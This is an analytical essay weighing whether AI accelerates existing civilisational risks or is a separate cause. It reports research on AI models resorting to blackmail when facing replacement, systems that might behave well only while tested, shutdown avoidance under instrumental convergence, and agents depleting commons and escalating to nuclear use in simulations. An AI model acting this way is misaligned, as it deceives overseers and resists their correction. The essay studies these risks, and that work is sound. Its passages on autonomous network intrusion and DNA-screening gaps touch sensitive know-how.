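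Farming also changed as growers replaced thousands of local crop varieties with a few that responded well to fertiliser. Bigger harvests required more water, pesticides and machinery, and the food supply came to depend on natural gas, which factories use to make ammonia for fertiliser.

Haber could hardly have predicted all this, since much of it depended on later inventions and a much larger population. But the article also lists city life, genetically modified crops and the clearing of the Amazon, which have many other causes. It acknowledges that the causal links vary, but does not weigh the harms against the famines that fertiliser prevented.

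Its example of leaded petrol points to a different problem. Thomas Midgley Jr., a chemist at General Motors, found in 1921 that adding lead stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, yet the last country to ban leaded petrol for cars did so only in 2021. According to the article, manufacturers often knew about such harms and did nothing, or even hid the evidence. In those cases the harm was easy enough to identify, but manufacturers had too little incentive to prevent it.

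The article recommends "yellow teaming", in which developers look for harms across a product's whole life, including harms that might arise from competitors' responses to it. It also recommends requiring developers to prove safety before releasing technologies that could cause a global catastrophe. This rule makes sense when a mistake could be irreversible, but applying it to every technology could have delayed fertiliser while people went hungry.

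Schmachtenberger himself has described a better tool that did no extra harm. When he discussed the article on the podcast The Great Simplification, he said that peoples of the Pacific Northwest had rules for using better fishing hooks to spend less time fishing rather than to catch more fish. If so, the effect of the better hooks depended more on the rules than on the hooks themselves.

### How defenders can catch up

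Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. For example, an army can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much.

Their model of software works in the same way. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker and defender each find *x* of them at random. The defender fixes the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. On average, that leaves:

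*x* × (*N* − *x*)/*N*

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better search tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws. Further improvements help the defender, until no flaws are left to exploit.

The result holds only if defenders can cover every weak point and a fully covered point withstands attack. If programmers add new flaws as fast as they fix old ones, defenders never catch up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that the result does not help organisations that fail to invest in defence.

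Missile defence probably never reaches the stage that favours defenders. If each side fires the same number of missiles and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, then on average 2 attacking missiles get through when each side fires 10, and 20 get through when each side fires 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work.

Their analysis undermines any general rule that more powerful technology favours harm. It offers less reassurance about catastrophes, because a civilisation has to survive the period when attackers have the advantage.

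### Developing protection first

One way to shorten that period is to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, as Bostrom recommends. Nielsen points out that the order matters because the danger of an invention depends on the state of the world when it arrives. A virus that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. The mathematician John von Neumann warned in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that find software flaws, which help attackers as well as defenders.

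Even a purely defensive technology can make war more likely. A country with a good missile shield might feel safe enough to strike first, so its rivals might build more missiles or attack before the shield is ready. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* therefore argues that peace depends more on statecraft than on invention, though it considers some protective work in biotechnology very promising. Vaccines and air filters threaten nobody, so they are less likely to provoke a rival.

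Companies may also have little reason to develop protection whose benefits go mostly to people who do not pay for it. Nielsen therefore thinks governments and other institutions have to supply much of this protection.

### DNA, screening and vaccines

Custom-made DNA cost several dollars per base, or genetic letter, in the early 2000s and less than 10 cents by the mid-2020s. The DNA for a virus with 10,000 bases would cost $40,000 at $4 a base and $800 at 8 cents. Turning that DNA into a working virus still takes skill and equipment, so the number of people able to do it has grown much less than the price has fallen.

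Many DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, which costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. But in 2024 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A law requiring better checks could close many of the gaps in screening without any new science.

Vaccines have become much faster to develop. The mumps vaccine took about four years in the 1960s. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines about 11 months later. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut that to 100 days. Cheap DNA also helps vaccine developers.

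Even 100 days could be too slow. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week reaches about 2 million cases in 100 days. If masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection lengthened the doubling time to two weeks, it would reach about 14,000. A vaccine also takes time to manufacture and distribute, so measures that slow the spread of any virus are especially valuable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity. Better tools may not be enough to reverse this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable protein-prediction program might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. Still, defence is weak partly because suppliers do not screen properly and governments spend little on preparation, and people can change both without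 waiting for a cure.

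## Whether advanced AI is an accelerant or a separate cause

The same AI program may help one person design a vaccine and another design a poison, so its effects depend partly on what its users want. Schmachtenberger's account of AI starts from this point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, his 2023 conversation with Hagens on The Great Simplification. The two recorded a second conversation about AI's environmental harms in June 2024, according to Resilience's *Silicon Dreams and Carbon Nightmares* (2024).

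### An argument that needs no rogue AI

Most of Schmachtenberger's argument assumes that AI does what its owners want. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems serve the goals of the organisations that build and use them, mainly profit and military advantage.
2. Those goals are narrow, so pursuing them more effectively does more damage to whatever they leave out.
3. AI makes people better at pursuing almost any goal, because it improves almost every other technology.
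4. Competitors who refuse to use AI lose to those who use it.
5. Therefore AI will speed up the damage that rivalry and growth already do, even if it never escapes human control.

To support the second premise, he said on The Great Simplification (2024) that companies pay only the costs they cannot avoid. He cited an estimate that cleaning up each year's output of PFAS, a family of very long-lasting chemicals, would cost about $16 trillion. The industry that makes them earns $30–40 billion a year. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the clean-up would cost at least 40 times what the industry earns.

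The third premise extends the military idea of "dual use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni use". Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI can help design drones, drugs, propaganda and the chips for better AI.

Schmachtenberger applies the argument to the environment by describing three effects of AI. Data centres use electricity, water and metals. AI also makes mining and drilling cheaper, so companies can exploit deposits that were previously unprofitable. If a tonne of ore sells for $100 and costs $110 to extract, mining it loses money, but a 15 per cent saving cuts the cost to $93.50 and makes it profitable. Finally, AI makes the whole economy grow, and people spend much of the extra income on things that take energy and materials. He thinks the data centres matter less than the other two effects.

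The premises do not quite establish the conclusion. If AI makes everyone better at everything, it also helps inspectors, vaccine makers and people negotiating treaties. Schmachtenberger has to add that harmful uses will gain more than protective ones. His reason is that careful developers lose ground to faster ones, who can then spend their early profits lobbying for rules that suit them. This reason applies to companies, but governments could still fund protective uses, as Nielsen recommends.

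### Accelerant, product or separate cause

AI could have any of three places in Schmachtenberger's theory, and each makes a different prediction about a world without rivalry.

| Placement | Why AI is dangerous | What would happen if rivalry ended |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerant | It makes existing causes act faster or more strongly | AI would have less rivalry to speed up |
| Product of the causes | Competitors build it quickly and neglect safety | Developers could slow down, and the danger would mostly disappear |
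| Separate cause | A capable system could have the wrong goals | Much of the danger would remain |

Schmachtenberger calls AI an accelerant when people control it. He counts it as a further risk only if it becomes fully autonomous, with its own goals and no off switch.

In the 2024 conversation, he also explained why people are building such systems so fast. Developers reason, he said, that someone will inevitably build an AI that surpasses humans, that whoever does so first will control the future, and that it had better be them. He observed that nobody who argues this way concludes that a competitor is better qualified and offers to help. By his account, concern about DeepMind's lead prompted the founding of OpenAI as a safety-minded non-profit, and some of its staff later left over safety concerns and founded Anthropic, which took $300 million from Google and joined the race.

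*Wetware's Default*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a clause in one leading developer's safety framework that allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system first. The clause is evidence that the company expected competitive pressure, but it doesn't prove that the company ever gave in to it.

Schmachtenberger doubts that the leading developers are as trapped as they say. A developer far behind may have no choice but to race, but he argued that the leaders have enough power to propose a binding agreement and don't propose one because they think they can win. If he is right, the multipolar trap only partly excuses them, because their ambition also drives the race.

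Even if rivalry explains why people build dangerous AI, the AI could still be a cause in its own right, because once an uncontrollable system existed, a treaty between its developers would come too late. Whether AI is a separate cause depends on whether such a system could arise without any rivalry.

### One careful developer with no competitors

Suppose only one organisation in the world can build advanced AI. It has all the money it needs, its staff are careful and well-meaning, and nobody will overtake it if it waits.

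Much of the danger would disappear if only one developer were building advanced AI, because it would never have to skip a test to beat a competitor and there would be one project instead of many. Suppose that ten racing developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them did so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If a lone developer's chance were 2 per cent, ending competition would cut the risk by 95 per cent. But the remaining risk would still be 20 times Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

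Those figures are invented, and the real ones depend on how hard it is to give a machine the right goals. Many of the alignment researchers who work on this problem think that a careful developer could easily fail. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains two ideas behind the concern, both developed by Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable AI could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many goals require the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful atoms.

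Neither thesis proves that a careful developer would end up with a badly chosen goal, but a machine can learn the wrong goal even when its developers choose a sensible one. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. They had rewarded the correct behaviour, but the program had learned something else that earned the same reward.

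The researchers could fix that fault by moving the coin around during training. It is much harder to foresee every way the real world will differ from an AI's training. Tests may not reveal the problem either, because a capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Even a developer that could wait as long as it liked might not know when the system was safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has worked on the problem for decades. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that when two podcast hosts asked Yudkowsky what to do, Yudkowsky said everything he had expected to work had failed. Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic researchers, however. More optimistic ones expect dangerous tendencies to show up first in weaker systems, where developers can study and correct them. A lone developer would have plenty of time to do this, so the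 thought experiment depends heavily on whether the warning signs would appear early enough.

The developer could also decide never to build the system, but even without competitors, it would be under pressure from millions of people who want what the system might provide. Schmachtenberger gave the example of a parent whose daughter is dying of cancer, and who would think it cruel to slow down research that might save her.

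An AI with no competitors would create another danger, even if it worked perfectly. Schmachtenberger thinks AI could eventually replace markets, because a system with enough sensors could track every resource in the economy. But whoever controlled it would have power that nobody could check. He considers this a dystopia, even if it prevented every other catastrophe.

### The reply about narrow goals

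A defender of Schmachtenberger can answer that the deeper cause remains even when a lone developer has no rivals. Schmachtenberger told Hagens in 2023 that "narrow goal achieving" ultimately drives the metacrisis, and that economic growth is one result of such goal-seeking. A machine that turns the world into paperclips is an extreme example of pursuing a narrow goal.

He also argues that better instructions would not solve the problem. An AI told to maximise economic output might promote war or addiction, since both can raise output. Its owners could tell it to consider inequality and carbon emissions too, but it could still damage whatever they had left out. Schmachtenberger thinks that any list of considerations would be incomplete, however long, and that a sufficiently powerful system would sacrifice what was missing.

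Schmachtenberger concluded that nobody can safely build increasingly general AI while pursuing anything narrower than "the thriving of all life in perpetuity". He said that even a group with that goal could only "possibly" build an AI that shared it. This concession means that ending rivalry and choosing better goals might still not be enough to make AI safe.

The reply works well for goals that people choose badly, but less well for the coin experiment, where the researchers chose a suitable goal and the program learned a different one. A developer devoted to all life on Earth could have the same problem. Wiser institutions might give the developer's engineers more time and encourage them to admit doubts, but the engineers would still need a way to find out what the machine had learned.

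"Narrow goals" is also even broader than "rivalry", since it covers a company's pursuit of profit, an anti-hunger campaign that damages the soil, and a machine that misinterprets its instructions. A defender could point instead to exponential technology, which is already on the usual list of causes, but would then have to accept that AI could cause a catastrophe without rivalry.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

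Alignment researchers usually describe a kind of disaster that Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes the existential catastrophe. If one careful developer could cause such an event by mistake, AI is a separate cause of existential risk.

She contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with, even though no single AI has taken over.

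The mechanism resembles the Cascade Institute's account of slow stresses and sudden triggers. Suppose a society can survive a shock of 100 units, and each disruption lowers that limit by 10 per cent. After seven disruptions the limit is about 48, so a shock of 50 would break the society. If people repaired half of each loss before the next disruption, it would take 14 disruptions to bring the limit below 50.

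Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk mostly supports the view of AI as an accelerant, since propaganda, crime and surveillance are much older than AI. It gives less support to Schmachtenberger's short list of causes, because she traces the danger to connections between systems and does not look for a common root. Her scenario is a thought experiment, so it can show how such a collapse might happen but not how likely it is. The last step, from collapse to permanent collapse, is the hardest to justify.

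*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could slowly, and perhaps permanently, lose influence over their institutions without any collapse. Governments and companies have always needed people to work, pay taxes, buy goods and fight. That need gives ordinary people some influence, even over rulers who care little about them. If AI filled all these roles better and more cheaply, institutions could keep running while responding less and less to what people wanted. Oil states are a partial precedent, because a government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' taxes.

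Competition would drive much of this. A company that kept its human managers might lose to one that replaced them, and a country that protected its workers might fall behind. In that respect the paper supports treating AI as an accelerant. But rivals have competed for thousands of years and still needed people, and only AI could end that need. Disempowerment could also happen without rivals, though probably more slowly. A world government might hand over one task after another because machines did them better, until nobody could take the work back. The paper therefore partly supports treating AI as a separate cause, even though every system in its scenario might be doing what someone asked.

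### Danger from within human institutions

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) comes closest to Schmachtenberger's view of AI as an accelerant. It argues that the main danger of human-level AI is "endogenous", meaning it comes from conflicts already present in human societies. People have never agreed on one set of goals, but they could live with their disagreements because decisions took time and most failures stayed local. AI could remove those delays.

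One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs that reacted within milliseconds helped drive American share prices down sharply in a few minutes. The programs traded at a new speed, but for the same motives traders had always had. A five-second pause in trading one important futures contract helped stop the fall, which suggests that people can sometimes limit an accelerant without changing anyone's motives.

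Sornette and colleagues call the picture of AI as an outside threat incomplete, but they do not reject it. Their explanation of AI misbehaviour could reconcile Schmachtenberger's theory with the possibility that a developer with no competitors builds a dangerous AI. In simulations run by Anthropic, many leading AI models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or conflicting goals. Sornette and colleagues attribute this to the human writing the models learned from, which is full of ultimatums, threats and unequal treaties. If they are right, a developer with no competitors could still build a ruthless AI, because the training data would contain centuries of human rivalry.

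They did not test this explanation by training a model without such writing. Even if the explanation is correct, ending rivalry now would not erase the written record of it, so the lone developer would still face the danger. Human conflict also cannot be the only source of wrong goals, because the program that ran past the coin had not learned from human writing and was not competing with anyone.

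## What the evidence shows about AI's effect on rivalry, resource use and destructive capability

Schmachtenberger argued in 2023 that AI would speed up rivalry, growth and destructive power, and there is now enough evidence to check parts of that argument. AI is an accelerant only if it makes one of these causes act faster or more strongly than it would without AI. Fierce competition over AI isn't enough to show this, because the same companies and countries might have competed just as hard over something else.

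### Safety projects that joined the race

The Civilization Research Institute uses much the same account of OpenAI and Anthropic as Schmachtenberger to show how people who set out to prevent harm get drawn into competition. The account is broadly accurate but gets some details wrong.

| The institute's account | What happened |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk gave OpenAI a starting grant of $100 million | Musk and other donors pledged $1 billion in 2015; OpenAI says Musk gave less than $45 million |
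| OpenAI switched to being a for-profit company | It added a profit-making arm in 2019 and restructured it in 2025, but the nonprofit kept formal control |
| Anthropic took $450 million from Google | Google was one of several investors in a $450 million funding round in 2023, and had invested about $300 million separately |
| Anthropic took billions from Amazon | Correct; Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024 |

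The institute repeats a joke that starting a nonprofit to reduce AI risk is the quickest way to increase it. The joke fits OpenAI better than it fits Anthropic, which was a company from the start.

These errors hardly affect the argument. A bigger weakness is that the institute doesn't consider what would have happened without the two companies. Google was already building large language models, so there would probably have been a race anyway, though perhaps a slower one.

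Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by the summer of 2022 but held back its release, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. One company's restraint therefore made little difference, much as Schmachtenberger would have predicted.

### What developers promise about competitors

Several developers' safety policies take competition into account. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which contains the clause mentioned earlier, lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly, and to make it only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

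In 2023 Anthropic pledged to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's clause, because Anthropic actually gave up a commitment and cited competition as a reason.

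Rival AI companies also copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic published the first policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models in September 2023, OpenAI followed within three months, and Google DeepMind did so in spring 2024. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous tendencies and published the results. Copying works best for measures that put a company at little disadvantage. A company that paused training would lose its competitive position, and no leading developer has offered a pause that its competitors could copy.

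### Washington and Beijing

President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July his administration published a national AI plan, *Winning the Race*, which calls for American dominance of the technology. China published its own plan the same month, proposing a world organisation for cooperation on AI, although the Chinese government has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

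Both plans mix competition and cooperation. The American plan would require federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, which would close some of the gaps that Esvelt's team exposed. The Chinese plan offers cooperation, but China gave up nothing by making the offer.

The two governments were already rivals in trade, technology and military power before AI became a priority, so it is hard to tell how much AI has intensified their rivalry and how much it has merely given them something new to compete over. Company spending is easier to measure. Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $250 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2024 and roughly $400 billion in 2025. Companies rarely increase such large budgets so fast, and executives at these four have given fear of falling behind on AI as one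 of the main reasons.

### AI players in commons and war games

If governments and companies hand decisions to AI systems, the way those systems compete will matter too. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a simulated lake fished by five AI agents. The lake held up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever was left each month doubled, up to that limit. Each agent could therefore take 10 tonnes a month forever, for a total of 50.

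Most of the 15 models in the study emptied the lake. The study also included similar games about a shared pasture and pollution. Across all three games, even the best model kept the resource going for a full year in an average of fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did much better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did.

More capable models do not necessarily cooperate better. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which each could contribute to a common fund or keep its money and still share in what the others gave. Several models trained to reason step by step contributed less than simpler ones, after calculating that free-riding earned more.

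In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London put three newer models in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. One model was cautious in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a deadline. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which restraint breaks down when players know the game is about to end.

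None of these results shows that AI competes more destructively than people do. Half of Milinski's human groups failed to avoid a loss they could all foresee. The models may also have responded as if the crises were fiction, since nobody would die if they chose badly. The experiments would be better evidence of acceleration if people had played the same games under the same rules.

### State laws and outside inspectors

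American states have begun to regulate the leading developers, which could weaken the race by binding all of them at once.

| State | Main requirements | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
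| Illinois | Similar rules, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

Obeying these laws does not put a company at a disadvantage to rivals that must obey them too. But the laws mostly require developers to disclose their practices and let them decide how much safety is enough. The penalties are also small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a first violation costs at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. In the lake example, a fine had to exceed a polluter's gain to change its behaviour, and releasing a model a few weeks before a competitor could easily be worth more than $1 million.

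Some developers have also given outsiders access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around fifteen employees and took no payment from the company.

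METR was free to disagree with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's report on the risks of automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Competition limited what METR could publish, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Cooperation depends on being able to see what others are doing, so rivalry did harm here by keeping this evidence from the public.

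There is strong evidence that rivalry speeds up AI development and weakens safety promises. The evidence for the reverse claim, that AI strengthens rivalry, is only moderate. Companies' spending supports it, but national policies might have been nearly as competitive without AI, and the game experiments did not compare AI with human players.

### Data centres and the rebound effect

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity. In November 2026 the IEA projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. The projection assumes that governments carry out the policies they have announced, and it implies growth of about 16 per cent a year.

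The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, falls about 13-fold a year. This fall in cost, combined with rising electricity use, looks like the rebound effect.

But the price of an answer can fall even if producing it takes just as much electricity, because chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. The table shows how fast the amount of AI work would have to grow to raise electricity use by 16 per cent a year, if all the electricity went to AI.

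| Yearly fall in energy per task | Yearly growth in work needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.16-fold |
| 3-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 13-fold | 15-fold |

The last row assumes that energy per task falls as fast as price. If the lower price caused all the extra work, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.06, because 13^1.06 is roughly 15. That is barely above 1, the level at which efficiency starts to increase total energy use. If better models or heavy investment caused even a modest part of the growth in demand, the true elasticity would be below 1, and the efficiency gains would have saved energy overall.

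Google has published some of the few direct measurements of AI's energy use. It reported that the energy for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. But its data centres used 27 per cent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. The monthly number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) processed by its AI systems grew about 50-fold in the year to spring 2025. Growth in use seems to have outweighed the saving per request. The comparison is imperfect because Google's electricity also runs YouTube and search and trains new models.

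Epoch AI's estimate also holds the quality of the answer constant, but many customers pay for a better answer once last year's becomes cheap. That answer comes from a larger model that reasons for longer and so uses more energy. Companies can therefore cut the energy needed for a given task every year while the energy used for a typical task hardly changes.

### Savings elsewhere in the economy

AI could prevent more carbon dioxide emissions than it causes. In a 2025 report, the IEA estimated that wide adoption of existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings, for example to run heating systems more efficiently, could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. That is roughly 5 per cent of emissions from energy, and several times what the IEA expected data centres to emit that year.

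This is a scenario, not a forecast. The IEA saw no sign that adoption was on course to reach that level and warned that rebound effects could cancel part of the saving. It also noted that the oil and gas industry was among the first to use AI, which helps it find deposits and drill more cheaply. This supports Schmachtenberger's worry that AI makes more extraction profitable. Nobody has yet measured whether such uses have added more emissions than other AI tools have saved.

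There is strong evidence that AI is accelerating the growth of electricity use in data centres. The evidence that it is accelerating resource use across the whole economy is weak, because it consists mainly of scenarios and scattered examples, some of which show savings. Schmachtenberger considers these wider economic effects more important than the data centres.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

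AI that helps build better AI could make all capabilities arrive sooner, including destructive ones. The most detailed public evidence on this comes from METR's visit to Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Much of the public case that AI is speeding up AI development rests on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports how much the result depends on the analysis. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, but its estimate of AI's contribution is tentative.

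| Question | Answer | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How fast have Anthropic's scores risen since October 2025, compared with before? | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Measurement |
| How much does that change with other methods of analysis? | From 1.1 to 2.9 times | Measurement |
| What if other developers' models are included? | 1.4 times | Measurement |
| How much of the current speed-up comes from AI? | About 80% | METR's judgement |
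| How much faster does AI make Anthropic's researchers? | About 10 times | Inference from a simple model |
| When might AI surpass people at nearly everything? | Within a year, if the speed-up compounds | Extrapolation |

The last two answers come from Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress depends on both computing power and better methods. If each contributed half of the old rate of progress and computing power keeps growing as before, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall rate, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. Under other plausible assumptions, the required speedup is closer to two times.

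Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C* matter equally, the rate at which new methods arrive is proportional to:

√(*L* × *C*)

With *C* fixed, doubling that rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

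METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that measured the benefit more directly. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is the gain from a newer model over an older one on a single task, so it neither confirms nor refutes the figure of 10.

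Forecasters have recently been too cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

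Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at twice the previous rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. The company meets the threshold if it either observes or expects such progress. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November the company agreed that it had, but said it based this more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed in current ones.

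### Attack and defence in software

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. A model first succeeded in April 2026, on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest network in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time.

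In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the quickest took just over five hours and about $50 of computing. Twelve straight successes would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of happening if the model's true success rate were below 78 per cent, so it can reliably beat this network under these conditions.

Real conditions would be harder than the test, in which nobody was watching the network for intruders and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the researchers had also switched off the safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what the public version would do. Even so, AI progressed from a weak network to a hardened one in only eight months. In response, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess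 their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Attackers already use AI outside the laboratory. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, however, and the AI sometimes invented results.

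AI also helps defenders. At a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such tools eventually favour defenders if they fix flaws before attackers can use them.

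A proof could go further by ruling out a whole class of flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, and a computer can check every step. Claude first had to fix bugs in some of the libraries. For one library, the proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer, so with AI this kind of defence takes far less expert work.

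But the proofs cover only the properties that someone chose to specify, and 123 libraries are a tiny share of the software in use. Proofs also don't prevent an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. Organisations benefit only if they install the verified versions, and many take months to install even ordinary security updates.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Delays like these are central to the case against expecting AI to transform everything quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving fast but argue that people and organisations will adapt more slowly, which will limit how fast society changes. If AI designed a new drug overnight, for example, the clinical trials would still take years. They want institutions to remove such obstacles where they can do so safely. The essay develops the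 view in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

They also doubt that benchmark results carry over to research as a whole. AI does best on tasks where a computer can easily check success, and they see a widening gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR's main estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so both findings could be right. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast at what benchmarks measure while its AI still cannot choose a good research question.

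The argument about institutions is more reassuring for some uses of AI than others. A hospital must persuade regulators, doctors and patients before using a new treatment, but a criminal needs nobody's permission to attack the hospital's computers. Slow institutions may therefore delay protection more than harm. Kapoor and colleagues would probably accept part of this, since they expect powerful models to remain widely available and consider society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence.

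Regulators face the same delay. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028, about 18 months later. If AI keeps improving at twice its old rate, models will advance as much in those 18 months as they used to in three years.

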